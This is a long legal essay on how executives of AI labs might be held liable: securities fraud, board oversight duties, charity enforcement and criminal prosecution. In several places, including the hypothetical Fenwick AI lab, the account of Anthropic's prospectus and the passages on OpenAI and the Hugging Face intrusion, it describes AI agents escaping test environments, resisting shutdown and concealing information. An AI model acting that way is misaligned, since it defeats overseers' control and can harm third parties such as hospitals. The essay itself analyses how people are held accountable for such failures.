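Executives have no general duty to tell investors everything that matters. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, but did not discuss an international rule that would sharply cut demand for it. Its shares fell about 41% when the effect became public. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 covering misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not pure silence, even when another regulation requires the company to speak. A lab that never mentions escaped agents is therefore safer under that provision than one that announces two escapes and leaves out ten more.

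Statements about AI safety are often opinions, such as "we believe this model is safe to release". The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), in which a pharmacy company told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if the speaker omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A chief executive who says "we believe this model is safe" while knowing that the safety team has objected or has not finished its tests has the same problem.

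### Section 11 and the people who sign

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement with the SEC. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business and its risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 imposes liability if the statement contained a material error when it took effect, or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. *Macquarie* therefore protects defendants less here, because some omissions can create liability even if they don't make any statement misleading.

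Buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed the registration statement, every director and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). The chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign it. Investors do not have to prove scienter (intent to deceive or recklessness), and they generally do not have to prove reliance. The company has almost no defence. An executive can avoid liability by proving due diligence, which means showing that after a reasonable investigation he or she had good grounds to believe the statement was true.

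Insiders rarely find that easy. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), the judge held the president and vice-president of a bowling-alley builder liable even though they had little education and may never have read the registration statement they signed. A chief executive of an AI lab who signed without asking about known incidents would have a weaker defence than they did, but one who asked and received a convincing false answer would have a much stronger one.

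The 1995 act gives a safe harbour to forecasts, but not to false accounts of what has already happened. A listed company and its executives are not liable to private plaintiffs for a forward-looking statement if they attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that they knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public), so predictions about safety in a first prospectus lack this protection. Courts may still find that prominent warnings made such a prediction harmless. The same prediction made on a call with analysts a year later would normally be protected.

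### A fall from $100 to $70

Suppose Fenwick AI sells ten million shares to the public at $100. Its registration statement, signed by its chief executive, Priya Nair, states that no agent has ever escaped a test. But one escaped two months earlier, and the head of safety told Nair by email. The shares climb to $130 and drift back to $100. Then a newspaper publishes the email, and the shares drop to $70. On the same day a rival releases a cheaper model, and Fenwick's lawyers show that this accounts for $10 of the $30 fall.

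| Investor, per share | Loss on paper | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in the offering at $100, sues at $70 | $30 | $20 | $20 |
| Bought on the exchange at $130, sues at $70 | $60 | $20 | $20 |
| Bought in the offering at $100, sold at $100 before the news | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both claims yield $20, but the calculations differ. Section 11 damages are the price paid, capped at the offering price of $100, minus the value when the investor sues. To reduce that amount, the defendants must prove that the rival caused part of the fall. Under Rule 10b-5 the investors must separate the two causes, and they would hire an economist to compare Fenwick's shares with those of similar companies on the day the price fell. If the economist can't separate the effects of the two pieces of news, the investors may lose the Rule 10b-5 claim but still recover the full $30 under Section 11. The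 1995 act also limits Rule 10b-5 damages when a share price recovers. If Fenwick's shares averaged $85 over the 90 days after the news, an investor who paid $100 could recover no more than $15.

Under Section 11, Fenwick, Nair and the other signers could owe up to $200 million in total if every original buyer still held their shares. Nair has no due diligence defence, because she had read the email. Her finance chief might have one if he had asked the head of safety and received a false denial. Rule 10b-5 easily reaches Nair and Fenwick, but probably not a finance chief who knew nothing.

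### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its registration statement on 1 June 2026, published the statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. About 80 of the draft's 261 pages covered risks, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown or conceal information. It also conceded that models' awareness of being evaluated significantly limits what it can learn about their safety.

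These passages protect the people who signed. Someone who bought shares after Anthropic published them can hardly say that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, hid the possibility of disaster. Reuters noted of SpaceX's filing in April that risk factors alert investors and also help shield companies from later liability (carried by CNA as *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access*).

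The protection can fail when a company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data for about three years. Staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosure would lead to regulatory scrutiny. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Investors sued Alphabet and executives including Larry Page and Sundar Pichai. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states revived key claims, holding that describing risks as purely future can mislead investors when some have already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. The same court ruled similarly in 2023 on Facebook, which had warned that data could be misused when Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. The Supreme Court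 agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without deciding it. Other appeals courts are less receptive to such claims, and one has treated risk factors as statements about the future that are rarely grounds for a lawsuit.

Anthropic appears to have drafted its filing with those rulings in mind. The public version gave recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI autonomy leading to unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also warned of hostile government action and listed actions the government had already taken, including a presidential order in February that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). SpaceX likewise wrote that loss of access to some markets "has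 occurred in the past".

A strong claim against Amodei would therefore need a serious incident that Anthropic knew about before the statement took effect in November but left out of it. Because the statement cited some incidents, the company would find it harder to argue that it had merely stayed silent about another.

Other complaints about the filing make weaker lawsuits. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, while calling the risk from current models low. Because Hubinger said this publicly weeks before the sale, investors can't easily claim that the company concealed it.

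The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accused Anthropic on 18 November of using its reputation for safety to win investors' confidence while retreating from its commitments. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that one of these commitments was to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic dropped it from its policy in February. This change, too, was public nine months before the sale. Private investors who bought earlier, while the promise stood, would have to prove that Anthropic's leaders never meant to keep it.

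Amodei's message on the day of the listing may be more useful to a future plaintiff, because he made the promises in his own name. He wrote that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and that the company would not give in to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). A court might dismiss this as too vague to rely on, and breaking the promise later would not prove fraud. An email from the same week fixing a release date regardless of test results would be much better evidence of fraud.

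### Where the three listings stand

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened on the Nasdaq exchange the next day at $111.50. They had fallen to $87.64 by 24 November, when ANI published *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. Someone who paid $111.50 had lost nearly $24 a share, but Section 11 damages are measured from no more than the offering price, so at $87.64 nobody had a claim worth anything under that section. The company and its early holders sold about 1.13 billion shares, so each dollar of decline below $83 would add as much as $1.1 billion in potential damages.

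Amodei sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million. Plaintiffs often cite such sales as evidence of a motive for fraud, but this one would persuade few judges because he sold only about 1.4% of his holdings, at the offering price.

Buyers on the exchange must also show that their shares were issued under the faulty registration statement, which the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) is a requirement for Section 11 claims. Existing holders usually agree not to sell for some months, so at first every share on the market comes from the offering. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let its non-founder employees sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If the registration statement did not cover those shares, buyers on the exchange may be unable to prove that theirs came from the offering.

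SpaceX, which sold its shares at $135 in June, has tried to prevent investor class actions altogether. Its bylaws send Section 11 claims to the Texas Business Court and would ultimately send Rule 10b-5 claims to private arbitration, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. Investors must bring their claims individually in either forum. The restrictions also cover claims against directors, officers and Musk, according to Mondaq's *SpaceX Becomes The First Major IPO Issuer To Implement The SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy*. The SEC opposed mandatory arbitration for shareholders until September 2025.

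If these bylaws hold, they may protect Musk better than any argument about the facts, because a shareholder who has lost $2,000 will not pay an economist to prove what moved the share price. Lawyers expect the bylaws to be challenged (Jarvis, 2026, *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*). SpaceX can cite a 2025 ruling in which a California appeals court enforced a carmaker's clause on where investors may sue (A&O Shearman, 2025, *California Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of Putative Class Action*). But that clause only moved the case to federal court, where class actions remain available.

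OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June. By late September Altman had signalled that it would not go ahead for now, because of mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Without a public offering, Section 11 does not apply to OpenAI, though Rule 10b-5 covers what Altman tells private investors. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general were already investigating the company. If OpenAI does list, a warning that regulators "could" investigate would therefore repeat the mistake alleged against Alphabet.

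As of early December 2026, there were no reports of investors suing an executive of Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceX over safety. The closest cases involve other kinds of claims. In November, shareholders sued on Alphabet's behalf over AI training data (Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). In June, former xAI engineer Devin Kim brought an employment claim against xAI and SpaceX, alleging that a supervisor fired him for raising safety concerns (CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*). Neither company responded to Reuters' request for comment. Investors' lawyers look for insiders like Kim as witnesses.

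### The prosecution of Albert Saniger

Prosecutors can charge a wilful breach of Rule 10b-5 as a crime. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of a private start-up called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate's app completed purchases on shopping websites, and Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI did the work. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC filed a parallel civil case.

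The charges are allegations, and they concern an exaggerated ability rather than a hidden danger. They also involve a figure that someone could check against the company's records. The statement "No agent has ever left our test environment" is much closer to that kind of claim than "Our system is safe," which contains no figure to check.

### Investors' losses and the public's risk

The obvious objection is that these suits protect investors rather than the people who were harmed. If a concealed flaw lets an agent disable a hospital, shareholders can sue over the fall in the share price, but the patients get nothing from the case. And because the company and its insurers usually pay on the executives' behalf, current shareholders largely compensate other shareholders, and some people belong to both groups.

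Supporters of investor suits answer that the suits also benefit outsiders by forcing companies to be honest. For example, Anthropic told investors in its amended filing that insurers might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Within days, lawyers for four non-profit groups quoted that admission in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a suit to restrain Anthropic and four other AI developers. The suit names no executives, but the disclosure that protects Amodei from his shareholders now helps people who own no shares argue that his company is dangerous. The SEC can also act where investors can't, because it need not prove reliance or loss, and it can ask a court to bar an executive from leading any public company.

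This answer works for lies and half-truths, but not for an executive who describes the danger accurately and carries on, which is roughly what Anthropic's critics say the company is doing. Materiality also depends on what investors care about, and they care about harm to strangers mainly to the extent that the company will have to pay for it. The threat of suits may even make executives less candid, since under *Macquarie* they are free to say nothing outside required filings.

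## The case for suing leaders who fail the company or its charitable mission

Shareholders have another claim that can succeed even against an executive who described every danger honestly. Directors and officers have a duty to look after their company. If they neglect a serious risk and the company loses money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, the company has a claim against them. A board will seldom sue itself or the chief executive it chose, so the law sometimes lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Any recovery goes to the company.

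This theory suits AI labs because some of them have promised to serve more than their shareholders. OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. A chief executive who neglects safety may therefore be failing the organisation's purpose. Shareholders, state attorneys general and perhaps donors can sue over that failure, but the general public can't.

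### Five cases on the duty of oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines the duties their leaders owe them. One is the duty of oversight, which requires directors and officers to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks and respond to warning signs.

The duty is usually named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have had controls to catch this. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure they have a reporting system for such information. An older Delaware case had let them wait until something made them suspicious. But Allen thought that only a sustained or systematic failure would make directors liable, and he approved a settlement in which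 Caremark's directors paid nothing. He called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", and Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) described this as still accurate.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff had not reported suspicious transactions connected to an investment fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach and held that directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore its reports. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The court treated this bad faith as disloyalty, which matters because a Delaware company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.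 AmSouth's shareholders lost because the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board.

Most later claims failed for similar reasons until a case involving Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. A listeria outbreak at the company killed three people in 2015. It recalled all its products, laid off more than a third of its workers and had to accept new investment that diluted its shareholders. A shareholder sued, alleging that inspectors had found problems at its plants since 2009 and that managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014. The board minutes for that year mentioned sanitation once, when an executive reported that an outside audit had gone well.

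A lower court dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder's actual complaint was that they had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Chief Justice Strine explained that the alleged failure was the board's own, since it had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to report on it. Safety was central to a company that sold only ice cream, so the court could infer that the directors had made no effort to monitor it.

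Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the claims against the directors proceed. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), she found it adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018. She found the same for the claim that the board ignored warning signs between that crash and the second, in March 2019. She dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The directors' insurers later paid to settle the case.

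Officers became easier to sue in January 2023, when Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that they owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. McDonald's shareholders had alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and committed some of it himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors owed the duty. Laster disagreed, because boards depend on officers to gather information and pass it upwards. McCarter & English's *The Court of Chancery Finds That Non-Director Officers Have Oversight Duties* notes that he considered the ruling a natural extension of precedent. An officer's duty generally covers his or her own area of responsibility. A chief executive's duty covers the whole company, and the duty of a lab's head of research would include overseeing how the lab tests its models.

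### When the board hears that agents have escaped

To see how these cases might apply, suppose that agents at Fenwick AI, the imaginary lab whose chief executive is Priya Nair, escape from its test environment in January, March and May. In June they escape again and disable a hospital's computers, and Fenwick pays the hospital $300 million. A shareholder sues the directors and Nair to recover that money for the company. The outcome would depend heavily on what the board's records showed about the first three escapes.

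| What the records show | Closest case | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff told Nair each time. The board had no safety committee and never asked for reports. | Blue Bell | The claim against the directors survives a motion to dismiss. Nair is also exposed, for not telling them. |
| The directors received three reports, asked no questions and approved a larger test. | Boeing (2021) | The claim against the directors survives. Nair's position depends on what she advised. |
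| The directors hired outside testers and delayed the next test by a month, but the repairs failed. | Boeing (2026) | The claim fails. |

The result in the last row favored directors whose repairs did not work because the duty is to make an honest effort, and a poor effort is not bad faith. Boeing's board benefited from this standard in August 2026, when Zurn dismissed a newer oversight suit. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the records showed that the board monitored the company's essential operations and had agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. A lab with competent lawyers will keep similar records, which its directors could use in the same defense.

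Fenwick's directors could also argue that an escaped agent is an ordinary business risk. Oversight claims work best when a company has broken a law, and both Blue Bell and Boeing were in heavily regulated industries. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit against directors of SolarWinds, a company whose software hackers had used to reach its customers, partly because shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break the law. Few safety laws have applied to AI labs, but a 2025 California law weakened this defence by requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report critical incidents.

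OpenAI's directors are in a better position than Blue Bell's because they have a Safety and Security Committee. Shareholders would have to find out what the committee was told before the attack on Hugging Face. If the leaders handling incidents did not understand the agents' communication, as OpenAI maintains, the committee may have heard nothing, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. Shareholders could reply that a board overseeing tests of dangerous models should require staff to report every sign of an escape. That argument fits *Marchand*, but the directors would have a strong answer if the committee had a real agenda. Since July the directors have known that OpenAI's agents can escape, so the further escape that California alleges occurred on 20 September may put them at greater personal legal risk than the first attack.

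### Getting past the board

A claim against a chief executive for harming the company belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf (a "derivative suit") must first either ask the board to act (a "demand") or show that asking would be futile. In Delaware, demand is futile if at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, for example because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves or are too close to someone who does.

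The inquiry can become personal. To pursue Blue Bell's chief executive, Paul Kruse, the shareholder needed to cast doubt on the independence of eight directors, and the lower court thought he had done so for seven. The Delaware Supreme Court added an eighth, W. J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his career to the Kruse family. The family had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after Rankin. A plaintiff suing the chief executive of an AI lab would look for similar ties, such as old friendships or investments in the same start-ups.

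The lawsuit against Fairhurst failed because of this rule. In March 2023 Laster found that McDonald's directors had responded to the signs of harassment, so the shareholders had no good claim against them. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) recounts that he then dismissed the whole lawsuit, because directors who had done nothing wrong could decide impartially whether to sue Fairhurst, and the shareholders had not asked them to. A conscientious board can therefore unintentionally protect a bad officer from shareholders, though it can still sue or fire the officer itself.

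Officers are more exposed than directors in derivative suits. Since 2022, Delaware has let company charters excuse officers from paying damages for carelessness, but not in these suits. A shareholder who gets past the demand rule can therefore seek damages from a chief executive for gross negligence without proving bad faith.

Shareholders can also get evidence earlier than most plaintiffs. Delaware lets them inspect certain company records before suing if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. But in 2025 the legislature limited inspection mainly to formal materials such as minutes and board presentations. These may show that a board ignored three escapes, but shareholders usually won't be able to get the email in which a chief executive overruled the safety team.

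### Who can enforce a public benefit

The directors of a public benefit corporation must consider people outside the company, but those people cannot enforce the duty, so this corporate form does not solve the narrowness of shareholder suits. Delaware's statute provides that directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. The family of a hospital patient whom Fenwick's agents harmed could not sue the company's directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and safety.

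Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in an unlisted company the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. For OpenAI, that would be about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation given in Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft and a few other investors could meet the threshold, but they invested to earn a return. In a listed company, the plaintiffs need 2% of the shares or $2 million in shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's late-November price, $2 million bought about 22,800 shares. A pension fund or a rich critic could afford that, so Anthropic's listing has made its directors' public duty much easier to enforce. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets listed companies set an ownership threshold of up to 3% for any derivative suit.

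A plaintiff with enough shares would still face a lenient standard. Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Unless the charter provides otherwise, when directors without a conflict of interest fail even this test, their failure does not count as disloyalty or bad faith in deciding whether they are excused from damages. With a typical charter, a plaintiff could at most win a court order, such as an injunction against releasing a particular model.

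### *Musk v. Altman*

As a donor, Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI's leaders to its charitable purpose. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million, and left its board in 2018 after a dispute over control. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California. By then Musk owned a competitor, xAI.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. A person who accepts money for a particular charitable purpose must use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created such a trust, and that the two men broke it by building a for-profit business that took over the charity. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*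 (2026). Musk also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach with a $10 billion investment in 2023.

Business Standard reported before the trial that Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their positions, reverse the conversion to a for-profit company and send any damages to OpenAI's charitable arm. His damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the larger figure that most headlines used. OpenAI called the suit a harassment campaign by Musk to slow down a competitor.

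The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk testified that his co-founders had taken his money, time and reputation and then turned the charity into a business. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and tried to fold it into his car company, Tesla. They denied promising that OpenAI would always remain a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers spent hours on the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023 and called two of the directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, as witnesses. They also questioned Brockman about his private journal.

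On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, so those claims had to date from no earlier than August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not apparent to him, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. The jury's finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft.

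Musk promised to appeal, but he would probably struggle, because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate xAI case about trade secrets. No appeals court ruling on Musk's charity claims had been reported by early December.

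The jurors rejected Musk's account of the timing, and in that sense the verdict was "substantive", as OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called it. But they did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust or whether Altman and Brockman had broken one. Nor did anyone decide whether a court should remove a chief executive for such a breach. The judge had heard only about an hour of testimony on remedies when the jury returned. Another donor could bring the same claim but would probably face the same problem with the time limit, since OpenAI's change of structure has been public for years. California's attorney general has longer, because state law allows ten years for suits against people who hold charitable assets.

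### The attorneys general and the OpenAI Foundation

A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue, so state attorneys general enforce its purpose on their behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit because the nonprofit is incorporated there. Given its mission, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in his state, wherever they are incorporated. Attorneys general can generally ask a court to remove a charity's directors or make them repay money they misused.

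Everyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said the petition contained "serious misconceptions".

Bonta and Jennings had real leverage that year because OpenAI wanted them not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI had first proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business altogether, and dropped that plan after the two officials intervened. In October 2025 they accepted a new structure in return for undertakings that included these:

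- On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings.
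- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the mission or control of the business. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter.

The safety rule is stricter than the ordinary duty in a public benefit corporation because it does not let directors balance safety against other interests. If minutes showed that they had approved a risky test to please investors, they would have broken a rule in the company's charter. A shareholder might argue that the 2% threshold does not apply to such a claim, though no court has ruled on that.

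The undertakings are much weaker as a way to reach individuals. The only parties to the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are the attorney general and the nonprofit. OpenAI's deputy general counsel signed for the nonprofit, and no executive promised anything personally. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. It also allows most of the nonprofit's directors to sit on the board of the business, so the people who should hold that board to account are largely its own members. They must take annual training on keeping the two roles apart, which seems a modest safeguard. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an article in the journalist's newsletter Obsolete, objected that the officials had let OpenAI abolish its limits on investors' profits.

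The Hugging Face intrusion gave both officials a reason to look at OpenAI again. At the start of October 2026, Bonta served a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In his November complaint, he says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation, but Bonta is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, so he does not have to prove that any director failed the charity. The memorandum reserves his rights, and he could still bring a charity claim if the documents supported one.

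Delaware has opened its own inquiry into OpenAI. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Jennings's department had served an investigative subpoena on the company. A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, and by early December Delaware had announced no claim against any director or officer. The most useful evidence would be the safety committee's records from May to July 2026. The committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and that includes tests with the safeguards off. If its members let the tests continue after learning that agents had reached the internet, they would have to explain how that served the mission. If nobody told them, Jennings would want to know which officer should have done so.

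## The case for criminal prosecution

The attorneys general investigating OpenAI can ask a civil court to restrict the company's testing or remove people from its charity's board. The argument for prosecution is that such an order, or even a large fine, may not change how a billionaire behaves. A company pays its own fines and can often pay or insure its executives' settlements, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them.

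The economist Dean Baker has more faith in financial penalties but wants the threat of prison as well. Writing in September 2026 on the progressive news site Common Dreams, he argued that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their peers should understand that a disaster could cost them their fortunes and put them in prison for "much of the rest of their lives". He compares them to drunk drivers, who can be jailed because they greatly raise the chance of a crash, and would treat a lab that tests models without appropriate safeguards the same way. He sets extinction aside and focuses on more ordinary disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls, falsifies data from a drug trial or scrambles a bank's records. He expects nothing from President Trump's Justice Department and looks to state prosecutors instead.

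The comparison to drunk driving answers the objection that criminal law applies only after someone is harmed, because drunk driving is a crime even if the driver gets home safely. But legislatures created that crime and set a specific limit, which in nearly every American state is a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Drivers can know the limit in advance, and police can test whether they exceed it. No statute sets out how many weeks of testing an AI model needs or which safeguards must stay on. Without one, a prosecutor has to persuade a jury that an executive's decision was criminal under laws written for other conduct.

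Unlike the Raines or a shareholder, prosecutors can subpoena a company's records before they accuse anyone, so they don't have to guess from outside who made a decision. But they must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and an executive can refuse to testify.

### Dotterweich, Park and the DeCosters

The responsible corporate officer doctrine already allows American courts to convict executives of violating certain public-welfare statutes without proof that they intended the violation or knew about it. The doctrine applies to officers who had the power to prevent the violation.

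The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. An appeals court reversed his conviction, holding that only the company could be guilty, but the Supreme Court reinstated it 5–4. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act placed the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He declined to define which employees stood in that relation, leaving that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

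Frankfurter also worried that if only companies were liable, illicit businesses would absorb their fines as a "license fee", a phrase he took from a congressional committee. Dotterweich's own penalty was light. The case database of the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) lists a $500 fine on each of the three counts, with two of the fines suspended, and 60 days' probation.

John Park ran a much larger business, Acme Markets, which had 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. The next year inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and some food there was still contaminated when they returned in March 1972. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", though he conceded that mostly the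 same people had been responsible for both warehouses. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the verdict and said that corporate officers must look for violations, correct them and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. Prosecutors must show that the officer's position carried the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that the officer failed to do so. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent it has a defence. If a similar law covered escaped AI agents, chief executives would struggle to use that defence, because even if they proved that nobody knew how to build a perfect sandbox, they could have declined to run the test.

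Jack DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison over a 2010 salmonella outbreak that led to the recall of roughly 500 million eggs. Investigators found rodents, falsified records and a bribed government inspector at their company, Quality Egg, according to Midpage's *United States v. Austin DeCoster* (2016). Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers, on the agreed basis that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. They paid the fines but appealed against the prison terms, which is some evidence that wealthy people fear prison more than fines.

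A federal appeals court upheld the DeCosters' prison sentences by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy (2016), in *United States v. Austin DeCoster*, rejected the argument that prison was unconstitutional for an offence that required no knowledge. But the DeCosters had ignored earlier positive tests for salmonella, and the trial judge concluded that neither was "a mere unaware corporate executive", according to Food Safety News' *8th Circuit approves jail sentences for egg men in 2-1 ruling* (2016). A chief executive who had received no warnings and had a working safety department would have a much better argument against prison.

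### A doctrine in search of a statute

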